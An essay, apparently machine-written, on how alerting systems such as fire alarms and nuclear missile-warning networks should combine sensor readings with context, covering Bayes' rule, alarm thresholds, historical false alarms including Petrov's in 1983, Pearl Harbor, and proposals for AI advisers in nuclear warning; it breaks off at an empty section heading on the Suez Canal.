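# Should automated alerting systems weigh outside context against their own sensor readings?

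## Readings, base rates and the cost of a wrong alarm

An automated alerting system, or monitor, takes in measurements or records and decides whether to raise an alarm. Smoke detectors, missile-warning networks, bedside heart monitors and the programs that banks run over card payments are all monitors. A monitor's reading is what its sensors or data feed report about the event it is built to detect. Context is information from other sources that bears on how likely the event is, such as the political situation, a patient's notes or a customer's travel plans. Most events that people build monitors for are rare, so most alarms are false alarms. A monitor with access to context could hold many of these back, but it could also hold back the alarm for a real fire or attack, resulting in a missed event.

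When a smoke detector goes off in a London office block during the day and the alarm monitoring company phones the fire brigade, the operator asks whether there is any sign of fire. If there is none, no fire engine goes. This daytime rule has applied to most commercial buildings since 29 October 2024, according to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* (2024). Automatic alarms made up 34% of the incidents that crews attended in 2025, about 47,500 calls, and fewer than 1% of the calls from non-residential buildings were fires, according to the brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*.

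Answering every automatic alarm does some harm. In *Unwanted Fire Call Signals (AFA)*, the report behind the decision, Pugsley and Powell (2024) count 127 road collisions involving brigade vehicles on their way to automatic alarms between April 2022 and October 2023. They also estimate what the brigade might miss by staying away. Of 86,405 calls over five years, 0.06%, or around fifty, were weekend daytime fires that a crew had to put out and that only a single call had reported. People in some of those buildings, though probably not all, would presumably have phoned if the rules had required it.

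The brigade is practising suppression, which means withholding a response that the reading alone would have triggered. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely a fire is, and on how much harm would come from missing a real fire or responding to a false alarm.

### From a reading to a probability

The base rate is how often an event occurs in situations of a given kind, before anyone looks at the reading. Together with context it gives the prior, the probability that the event is happening before the reading comes in. The probability after the reading is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 1 in 100 becomes odds of 1 to 99:

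posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is if the event is real than if it is not. For a sensor that fires in 99% of real events and 1% of quiet periods, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 99. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by 99, giving 99 to 9,999, or about 1 to 101, so about 1% of alarms are real. Equivalently, in a million periods the sensor catches 99 of the 100 real events and fires in 9,999 of the 999,900 quiet periods.

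Now suppose the same sensor gives the same reading, but context puts the situation in a more dangerous class, where the base rate is 1 in 100. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 99 to 99, so the alarm is real half the time.

Most people who hear "99% accurate" greatly overestimate the chance that a positive result is correct in the 1-in-10,000 case. They judge by the quality of the test and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake psychologists and statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same numbers for a medical test and then applied the reasoning to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, with two daily intrusions that each affect ten records, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000. If a detector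 catches 70% of intrusions and fires on one harmless record in 100,000, its likelihood ratio is 70,000, yet only 58% of its alarms are real. Catching every intrusion raises that figure only to 66%. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the figure falls to about 2%, even if the detector still catches every intrusion.

Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed these base rates rather than measured them, but his conclusion holds even if they are well off. When events are rare, the false alarm rate limits a detector far more than its ability to spot the event does. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed, though some that matched known attack patterns came close to the target. He also cited studies of operators in power stations and other plants, which suggested that most people lose faith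 in a device well before half its alarms are false, after which they may ignore the real ones too.

### The alarm threshold

A 1% chance of a real event may or may not justify an alarm. Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the event is real, and that if it is real, acting prevents damage L. When the probability of the event is p, staying silent costs pL on average. Acting costs C for certain. So acting is cheaper when pL is greater than C, that is, when

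p > C / L

The right-hand side is the alarm threshold. If acting costs at least as much as the damage it would prevent, no probability is high enough to justify an alarm.

*How to use early warning information*, a chapter of a California Institute of Technology thesis, derives this rule for people who get a few seconds' notice of earthquake shaking. A user whose possible damage is five times the cost of acting has a threshold of 20%, and should sometimes act even when the best estimate of the coming shaking is below the level that does damage. If the possible damage is only one and a half times the cost, the threshold is 67%, and the user should sometimes do nothing even when the best estimate is above that level. The cost of stopping lifts at the nearest floor is small compared with the damage it might prevent, but the same may not be true of shutting down a nuclear power plant.

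For the sensor in the example above, the two halves of the problem fit together like this:

| Base rate | Chance that an alarm is real | Acting costs a fifth of the damage (threshold 20%) | Acting costs a thousandth of the damage (threshold 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | raise the alarm | raise the alarm |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | stay silent | raise the alarm |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | stay silent | stay silent |

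Context moves a case up or down the rows. Costs move it from one column to another. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, puts both into a single condition. Following a warning system beats never acting, on average, only if

H / F > [C / (L − C)] × [(1 − s) / s]

where H is the share of real events that set off a warning, F is the share of non-events that do, and s is the base rate. The left side is the likelihood ratio of a warning. The right side is the threshold written as odds, multiplied by the odds against the event. With a 20% threshold and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sensor needs a likelihood ratio of about 2,500 to be worth obeying. If context raises the base rate to 1 in 100, a ratio of 25 will do. The example sensor, at 99, fails the one test and passes the other.

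This rule minimises the average loss, which is not everyone's goal. Stephenson simulated a month of daily warnings for a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. The average loss was lowest when the system gave a false warning on 8% of quiet days. For a user who cared about the worst month in a hundred, the best rate was 23%. Somebody who could not survive a very bad month should therefore accept many more false alarms than the rule allows.

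People often confuse the probability that an alarm is real with the threshold for acting on it, partly because the word "risk" covers both. Under the London rules, the brigade still sends a fire engine to alarms in hotels, hospitals, care homes and prisons at any hour, without anyone confirming a fire. An alarm in a hotel need not be any more likely to be real than one in an office, but people asleep behind closed doors may die if help comes late, so L is larger and the threshold lower. After a public consultation the brigade added schools and listed buildings, which Pugsley and Powell justify by the harm a fire there would do. If a caller cannot say whether a building is residential, the operator treats it as residential.

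Even the time of day matters mainly because it changes how much harm a delay could do. Pugsley and Powell expect most commercial buildings to have staff on site by day who can check for a fire and phone it in, so waiting for a call loses a few minutes, while waiting at night might mean losing the building.

Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, argue that a warning system should take probability and losses as separate, explicit inputs, and found that many working systems do not. At the time, the UK Met Office's tool for drafting severe weather warnings picked a colour from a grid of likelihood against impact, without stating the losses from a false alarm or a miss. Their own system stated its loss figures, so others could dispute them. For a general member of the public, it issued more high-level warnings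 than the Met Office tool did.

Mixing an event's probability with its severity causes problems when one system feeds another. Suppose a monitor's designers make it report a 30% probability where the evidence supports 3%, because the event would be terrible. If the operators have already set a low alarm threshold for the same reason, the severity counts twice. The threshold rule works only if the reported probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the alarms rated 20% likely to be real are real.

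Instead of acting at once or staying silent, a system can often test further or wait. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out two thresholds for doctors, who should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test further in between, where a test is worth its risks. The London operator's question over the phone is a test of this kind that takes little effort. Waiting can serve the same purpose. In the earthquake chapter's analysis, a user with time to spare should always wait for a better estimate, until the last moment when acting still works. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting policies for network alarms, because acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

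### Three things called context

People use "context" for three kinds of information, and each enters Bayes' rule at a different place.

Some outside context concerns the condition of the sensor, such as a failed self-test, a maintenance log or dust in the detector. A smoke detector in bad repair may fire nearly as often in clean air as in smoke, which brings its likelihood ratio down towards 1. A human source can also be unreliable. In an example from *The Certainty Factor Model*, Dr. Watson tells his neighbour Mr. Holmes that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing, and Holmes then remembers that Watson is a practical joker.

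Holmes decides to phone another neighbour before rushing home. This is corroboration, which means checking a reading against a second sensor that works in a different way. The second source has its own likelihood ratio, which multiplies the first. London Fire Brigade does not treat several smoke detectors going off together as a confirmed fire, but it does send a fire engine when a sprinkler flow switch goes off. Steam or dust that sets off one smoke detector can easily set off the one next to it, but it does not make water run through a sprinkler pipe.

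The remaining kind of context is knowledge of the wider situation, which mostly affects the prior probability. In 1983, for example, a Soviet officer weighed a satellite report of American missiles against his beliefs about how a nuclear war would start. An earthquake system uses the same kind of knowledge when it accounts for how much more common small shocks are than large ones.

Whether monitors should weigh context against their own readings is mainly a question about knowledge of the situation. Few people would object to a monitor that checks its own wiring or consults a second instrument, since both bear directly on the current reading. Knowledge of the situation describes a class of cases, to which the current case may be an exception, and it can be out of date. If an opponent causes the event, the opponent can also choose the situation. Axelsson cites security lore, in print by 1948,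 that a burglar should tackle an alarmed building during normal operations, because staff who are used to false alarms will be slow to react. He also notes that if a system learns what normal behaviour looks like, an attacker may be able to teach it to accept the attack as normal.

### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only under a condition that Kim and Pearl (1983), in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, set out for several signs of one cause. Once it is settled whether the event is happening, one sign must carry no further information about the other. In symbols, if Y is the state of the event and X and Z are two readings,

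P(X, Z | Y) = P(X | Y) × P(Z | Y)

The readings will still tend to agree, because a real event sets off both. The condition rules out any other reason for them to agree.

Wrongly assuming that sensors err independently can make an event seem far more likely than it is. Take two of the sensors from the earlier example, each with a likelihood ratio of 99, and a base rate of 1 in 10,000. If their errors are independent, two alarms together have a ratio of 9,801, and the event is real about half the time. Suppose instead that half of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also trips the second. Once the first has fired, the second is only about twice as likely to fire when the event is real as when it isn't. The combined ratio is then about 196, and the chance that the event is real is 2%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault trips both sensors. If that happens every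 time, the second alarm adds no evidence.

Context can also violate the condition. If an analyst writes that the network "looks under attack today" after looking at the alarms, a monitor that raises its prior because of the note and then updates on the same alarms counts that evidence twice.

The other failure is subtler, because context may change how the sensor behaves without changing the probability of the event. In Kim and Pearl's version of the Holmes story, the neighbour's call is honest, but Holmes recalls that an earthquake set off the alarm last time. Driving home, he hears on the radio about an earthquake 200 miles away. The news should reassure him even though earthquakes do not make burglaries rarer, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm.

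The University of Washington lecture slides *Inference* show how large the effect can be in this example. A burglary has a probability of 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002. With no earthquake, the alarm rings in 94% of burglaries and 1% of the time when there is no burglary, a likelihood ratio of 94. During an earthquake, it rings in 95% of burglaries and 29% of the time when there is no burglary, so the ratio falls to about 3.3. Given a ringing alarm, the probability of a burglary is about 8% before the radio reports the earthquake and 0.3% afterward. A monitor that let context change only the prior would have stayed at 8%, because the earthquake doesn't change the prior probability of a burglary.

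*The Certainty Factor Model* traces the flaws of an earlier scheme for uncertain reasoning to this kind of mistake. The scheme treated uncertain rules as self-contained, like rules of logic. In logic, "if A then B" holds whatever else is true, but the strength of a rule such as "if the alarm rings, suspect a burglar" depends on what else could have set off the alarm.

Sometimes context changes both the prior probability of a fire and the strength of the evidence an alarm provides, and these effects can work in opposite directions. *London Fire Brigade Data analysis* (Zivkow and Storer, 2026) reports that London's crews attended 117 fires on Bonfire Night in 2025, against a daily average of about 54 that year. A monitor might reasonably double its prior for the evening. But if smoke from bonfires and fireworks also doubled the rate at which detectors go off with nothing burning inside, the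 likelihood ratio would halve, and each alarm would be about as likely to be real as on any other night.

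## False missile warnings, 1960 to 1995

Missile warning is a difficult case for the threshold rule, because a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm could do as much harm as a real attack. In that case, the rule would forbid a launch however likely the attack was. Even a doubtful warning may still justify a smaller response, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft, because they can start their engines and then switch them off.

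*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference call among US command posts. Duty officers assessed a detection together at the first level, senior commanders joined at the second, and the President would have joined at the third. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine calls, many of them about heat sources that resembled a launch, and 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four warnings reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third.

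### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland, which had started work five days earlier, picked up echoes that looked like missiles. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the usual account, in which NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, received signals of a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. In the popular version, which Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* repeats, a senior officer named Slemon asked NORAD's intelligence chief where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York. Slemon reasoned that the Soviet Union would not attack with its leader there, and called off the alert.

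*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the system predicted no impact points, and that NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers, both treated the alarm as false. Its account of the alarm does not mention Khrushchev. Investigators then traced the echoes to the moon, and engineers changed the radar's filtering.

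Slemon may still have asked the question. If he did, the answer was good evidence against an attack ordered from Moscow, but weaker evidence against an accidental launch. Even without that answer, the reading gave reason for doubt, because it showed no impact point, which a missile on its way to America would have.

### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, without the President. Crews controlling the land-based missiles received a preliminary warning.

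*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House document, relays the explanation Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. A simulated attack had appeared on NORAD's live displays, and staff there could not immediately tell that it was a simulation. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. By Brown's account, they judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

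*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that software for testing NORAD's computers somehow sent its simulated attack to the regular display, and that NORAD could never reproduce the failure. It says newspapers distorted this when they reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

The following summer's alarms came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check its communication lines. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

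At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to start their engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that the Pentagon's display later showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers dismissed the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because a conference call had triggered its launch procedure.

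Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again. SAC then changed its rule to require its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

The date of one well-known false alarm is uncertain. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a phone call at 3 a.m. warning that 2,200 missiles were coming, and learned it was a false alarm a minute before he was going to call the President. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better, since the 1979 alarm began shortly before 9 a.m.

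In both years the officers relied on corroboration, and political context had little visible influence on their decisions. They were also lucky that the sensors were detecting no launches. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been in crisis.

### Petrov's three reasons

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new Soviet satellite network. The satellites monitored American missile fields for the infrared light of rocket engines. Oko reported one launch, then four more.

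Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the likely cause. Oko's designers had the satellites view the missile fields from a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from clouds. But near the equinox, the sun, a satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, could then reflect sunlight at the satellite, and each bright patch could look like a launch. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the Soviet Union's apparent next step, which was to station another satellite where it could see the same fields from a different angle.

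Petrov, who had no authority to launch missiles, reported that the alarm was false. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the reporting chain ran from him to the headquarters of the warning system, then to the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Accounts disagree on whether the computer had already sent them the alert automatically. Soviet policy was probably to launch only once an attack was under way, which would have left time for others to catch the error. It is therefore hard to know how close the alarm came to causing a war.

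Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives three reasons for Petrov's doubt: five missiles were too few, the satellites were unreliable, and the radars had detected nothing. These reasons rest on different kinds of evidence, some better than others.

Petrov doubted that the satellites were working properly. Chatham House reports that twelve Oko satellites had already failed and that Petrov had spent weeks debugging the main computer. He also became suspicious because the system gave its alert the highest reliability grade, which he thought should have been impossible under that night's conditions. All this made an Oko alarm weaker evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1, regardless of how likely a US attack was beforehand.

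The radars could corroborate a satellite warning, but not immediately. They could detect a warhead only after it had risen above the horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes of warning, against 30 for the satellites. For roughly the first quarter of an hour, they would have detected nothing whether or not missiles were on the way. If Petrov decided within a few minutes, as the accounts suggest, the lack of a radar detection was almost no evidence either way. Chatham House adds that he checked other Oko satellites and that their readings matched. This is hard to reconcile with a rare alignment that caused a false reading on the one satellite on watch. If he did find matching readings, they would show that agreement between sensors of the same design can be very weak evidence.

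Petrov's belief about how a war would begin was also situational context, but it mainly affected how well the number of missiles fitted a real attack, rather than the prior odds of one. Suppose that half of all false alarms would show a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in a hundred would. Seeing a handful then divides the odds of an attack by fifty. If one real attack in ten would begin that way, it divides them by only five. Nobody had any data to choose between these figures.

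### Would anyone start a war with five missiles?

A massive first strike aims to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be used. Five missiles could not have done that, but they might have killed the Soviet leadership or destroyed its command posts. Soviet officials feared such a strike, and during the 1980s they built Perimeter, a system that could order retaliation if the leadership were dead.

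Intercontinental missiles from Montana would have been a strange choice for a small first strike because they took about half an hour to arrive. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, much closer to their targets. Petrov's premise that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles was therefore fairly sound for the reading he had, but less sound as a general rule. An opponent who learned that a monitor dismissed every attack of five missiles or fewer would know how many it could fire first. Petrov was also watching the count rise, so the five launches might have been the first of several hundred.

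The same premise could also have made a false alarm more dangerous. Forden points out that if sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake. The number of reflecting clouds over Montana was unrelated to American intentions, but under Petrov's rule, a large number of apparent launches would have counted as strong evidence of war.

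Petrov later gave another argument: "You can do little damage with just five missiles." Unless the five were aimed at the leadership, most Soviet forces would have survived to retaliate, so waiting for the radars would have done little harm even if the attack was real. This seems a better reason for restraint than the claim that nobody would attack that way.

He also said, late in life, that he had put the odds at 50/50. If so, he reported a false alarm with much more certainty than he felt. That may well have been the right decision, given what a mistaken confirmation could have led to. But when a monitor reports a 50% chance as a "false alarm", the report depends on a judgment about which mistake would be worse, and the people receiving it may not know that this judgment has been made for them.

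The wider political context, however, made a real attack seem more plausible. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had mistaken a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and shot it down, killing 269 people. In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, had made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). In 1990 a US intelligence board concluded that the United States may inadvertently have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

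The Soviet Union even had software for weighing this kind of context. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes VRYAN, a program begun in 1979 that estimated the risk of an American first strike from political, military and economic indicators. Much of the intelligence gathered for the same purpose was inflated, and the alarming reports led officials to ask for more. The 1983 false alarm is the case people most often cite for letting context overrule a sensor, but if Oko had taken its prior from an official assessment like VRYAN's, it would have been more likely to classify the reflections as missiles.

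### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, the Black Brant XII, from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. To officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station, its altitude and range looked much like those of a Trident II, the missile carried by American submarines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Forden explains that a single missile frightened Russian officers because a Trident on a similar path could explode a warhead high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars, presumably to clear the way for more missiles.

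Unlike the radar at Thule, this radar had detected a rocket. A working self-test would not have explained the reading, and a second sensor might well have confirmed it. Sensors had also detected real missiles in March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired four in a training exercise and the apparent path of one led senior American officers to hold a conference. In such cases the sensors are right, and people need to know whose rocket it is and what it is for.

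On 21 December, Norwegian scientists had asked their foreign ministry to notify neighbouring countries of a launch between 15 January and 10 February, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the notice got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and apparently never reached the missile force's command centre, but Chatham House says nobody knows whether the relevant authorities received it.

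Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, which strongly favoured an innocent explanation. But this rocket was much larger than the earlier ones, so the operators had some reason to treat it differently. The launch notice would have helped, but it would not have been conclusive. It covered 27 days, and an attacker could exploit a monitor that dismissed every launch from that area during an announced window. The rocket was heading away from Russia, which was better evidence that it was harmless.

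Accounts also differ on how serious the episode became. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden infers that the briefcase must have shown no attack, since Russian satellites were then watching the American missile fields around the clock. Chatham House finds it unclear when Yeltsin became involved. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described a brief alarm that followed a mistaken news report that Russia had shot down a missile. Norway gave notice of a similar launch in 1999, and Russian forces detected the rocket and announced that it posed no threat.

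### Dual phenomenology

The main safeguard in the American system is dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor, relying on different physical effects, to both detect an attack. Satellites detect the infrared light of burning rocket motors, and ground radars then track the missiles as solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud can set off an infrared sensor but gives no radar echo like a warhead's, while the moon returns a radar signal but doesn't burn like a rocket. Because the two kinds of sensor share few causes of error, multiplying their likelihood ratios is nearly correct.

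After 1983, the Soviet Union added a more limited remedy, a satellite that watched from a second angle. This dealt with reflections, but the new satellite could still share other faults with the old ones. A second kind of sensor also does not help if the error arises after the sensors, as it did in 1979 and 1980. In those cases, it helped that officers had a separate route for seeing the sensor data before NORAD's computers had processed them.

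Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack leaves less time to respond. Wainstein and colleagues estimated that radar gave about 15 minutes' warning of missiles coming over the North Pole and that satellites might extend this to 27, so waiting for both would lose about 12 minutes. Requiring both sensors to detect an attack also increases the number of attacks missed. If each sensor misses 1% of attacks and the failures are independent, the combined system misses about 2%.

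An opponent can make this worse by disabling one of the sensors. Wainstein and colleagues noted that an attacker could deceive, black out or destroy the northern radars, but that defenders might treat any such interference as a sign of attack. A working radar that detects no missiles is evidence against an attack, whereas an outage may be evidence of one. In his 1979 memo, Brown told Carter that the sensors showing no missiles had been operating normally.

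Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China's system probably lacks dual phenomenology, although it has both infrared satellites and large radars. They cite Chinese research on fusion, which China may be relying on instead, in which software combines data from many sensors into a single assessment. An officer who sees only the combined assessment may be unable to tell whether two kinds of sensor agree, or whether a high-confidence reading from one has outweighed the other's failure to detect anything. Richter and Tom also point to the value Chinese military writers place on speed, and to an earlier survey of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI, in which the main worry was missed events.

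This evidence is indirect, because technical papers show what engineers are studying, which may differ from what the secret launch rules require. Richter and Tom acknowledge that a confident judgement is difficult. Fusion is also compatible with dual phenomenology, as long as the software keeps a separate assessment for each kind of sensor and officers look at both.

### An adviser that argues for doubt

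The debate about AI in American warning systems is partly about the same problem. In 2025, US Strategic Command told the Senate that it would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a decision on nuclear use (Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). Humans were in the loop in every incident described here. In 1979 they did well because they could see evidence from outside the faulty system.

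In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 simulation for a real attack. A realistic exercise supplies all the readings that an attack would produce, so only someone who could look beyond those readings would notice the error. But Brown's memo suggests that this depends on where the AI gets its data. The simulation had reached NORAD's displays, while the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing. An AI that read only the displays would have been fooled, but one that also read the raw feeds would have received the same contradictory data that the officers saw within a minute.

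Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed an AI adviser that would look for evidence that an alert was false and make that case to frightened decision-makers. Its developers would train it on past false alerts and failures. The idea has some appeal because each of the alarms from 1960 to 1995 had an innocent explanation, and the people judging them were under great pressure to consider the possibility that an attack was real.

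The biggest difficulty is the training data. Every past alert of this kind was false, so a program that called all of them false would get a perfect score without learning to recognise an attack. Messmer (2025) adds in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that there are few data from nuclear crises, and that they differ from peacetime data. Developers could simulate attacks, but the program would learn its designers' beliefs about how an attack would look, perhaps including the belief that no attack would begin with only five missiles.

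New faults are also likely to differ from old ones. After the 1979 alarm, the Pentagon built a separate facility for tests and training, but seven months later a chip failed. Lin doubts that AI is better than people at anticipating new kinds of problems. If an opponent found out which patterns the adviser associated with malfunctions, it could try to make the start of an attack look like a malfunction.

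If an advocate program argues for a false alarm every time, its doing so is not evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is 1). Its arguments are useful only if they are noticeably weaker when the attack is real and officers can tell the difference in a few minutes. Messmer worries that officers would have neither the time nor the information to challenge a neural network's conclusion. Experiments on trust in automated advice could test how far they would defer to it. A more modest program might just check whether the raw feeds match the displays, whether the silent sensors are working and whether any country has announced a launch.

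Speed raises a different objection. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argues that AI can speed up detection far more than it can speed up judging an opponent's intentions. Leaders may then take precautions before they understand the warning. The opponent sees them and responds, and the response looks like confirmation of the warning. An alerting system that treated this response as independent context would be mistaken, because its own warning led to the response.

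### A record without attacks

Sankaran offers both Petrov and Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, as models. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, some Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Perroots advised against raising American readiness in response, and the crisis passed. The intelligence board's 1990 report called this a "fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". The reports of Soviet activity were true, and Perroots later admitted he was unsure what he would have advised had he known its full extent.

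To judge how much an officer's doubt is worth, we would need to know how often officers doubt false alarms and how often they would doubt a real attack. The incidents from 1960 to 1995 provide some evidence about the first and none about the second. Officers who dismissed every warning out of habit would have produced the same record. The record includes no case like Pearl Harbor, where an officer explained away a radar contact that turned out to be the attacking aircraft.

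Sensors are easier to assess than a person's decision whether to believe them, because countries test missiles. In 1966 and 1967 an American system that bounced radio signals off the upper atmosphere detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, or 94%, according to Wainstein and colleagues. No such trials exist for the human decision. The 1979 simulation was accidentally the closest thing to one, but the satellites and radars had detected nothing, so the officers were right to reject it.

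Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in June 1980 that he was determined that repeated false alarms would not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater praised the controllers for recognising bad data, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the errors.

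## Real threats dismissed because of context: Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and Air France 447

The reading at Pearl Harbor was correct, unlike those in the false missile alarms. On 7 December 1941, an American officer in Hawaii mistook approaching Japanese bombers for friendly aircraft. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence officers interpreted two armies' preparations for war as an exercise and a defensive deployment. In June 2009, software on an Air France airliner rejected measurements that showed the aircraft stalling, and the stall warning stopped.

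### The contact north of Oahu

At 7 a.m. that Sunday, every Army radar station on Oahu shut down except the one at Opana, near the island's northern tip, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. Two minutes later Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, still at their set, picked up a large group of aircraft. Elliott later told the Joint Committee of Congress investigating the attack that the first echo was 136 or 137 miles away. The two men followed the aircraft until about 7:40, when background interference hid them.

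Lockard phoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where the staff who plotted contacts had just gone to breakfast. The only officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. His testimony to an early official inquiry appears in the Roberts Commission's *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*. By his account, the call came at about 7:20, and the operator reported what he thought was a large number of aircraft. Tyler considered this for a moment and told him not to worry about it. Half an hour later he saw what he took for Navy bombers practising over Pearl Harbor. He learned of the attack shortly after eight, when a sergeant phoned from one of the airfields being attacked.

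American B-17 bombers were due from San Francisco that day, and DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana, Pearl Harbor, Hawaii* gives them as the reason for the answer Lockard received. But Tyler testified that he did not know they were coming. He had heard a radio station on his way to work before dawn and guessed that bombers were coming, presumably because crews flying from the mainland steered by its signal. He guessed correctly, and his mistake was to assume that the radar echoes came from those bombers.

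Tyler had some reason to think an attack unlikely. He had seen the plotting board in use only once before. Aircraft had been appearing on it since about 6:10, the Navy usually kept its movements secret, and he believed the morning's work was a practice run. He then attributed the contact to the bombers he was expecting, much as the earthquake accounted for the burglar alarm in Kim and Pearl's story.

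An explanation of this kind has to fit the reading, and the bombers fitted badly. They were coming from San Francisco, which is north-east of Hawaii, but the echoes were almost due north. Tyler seems to have noticed, because he told the commission he had thought the planes were off course. The number of aircraft was also suspiciously large. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that one flight of bombers in twenty would stray that far, that one in ten would look so large on the radar, and that an attack would nearly always have both features. If the features are independent, together they multiply the odds of an attack by about 200. Someone who had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 should then have raised it to about 17%. Even figures much more favourable to Tyler's decision would have justified a phone call.

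Tyler testified that he called no one. If he had asked only whether B-17s were due, the answer would have been yes, and he would have become more confident in his mistake. He would have needed to ask how many were coming and from which direction, so that he could compare the answers with what Lockard was seeing.

A correct warning might have achieved less than people imagine, because nobody was ready to respond that morning. Half an hour's notice might still have let gun crews reach their weapons and pilots move some of the 188 aircraft that the attack destroyed or badly damaged. Tyler had no controller on duty with him and admitted that he had very little idea of his duties. Much of the blame therefore belongs to whoever staffed the warning centre as if for a drill.

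### The fourth build-up on the Suez Canal

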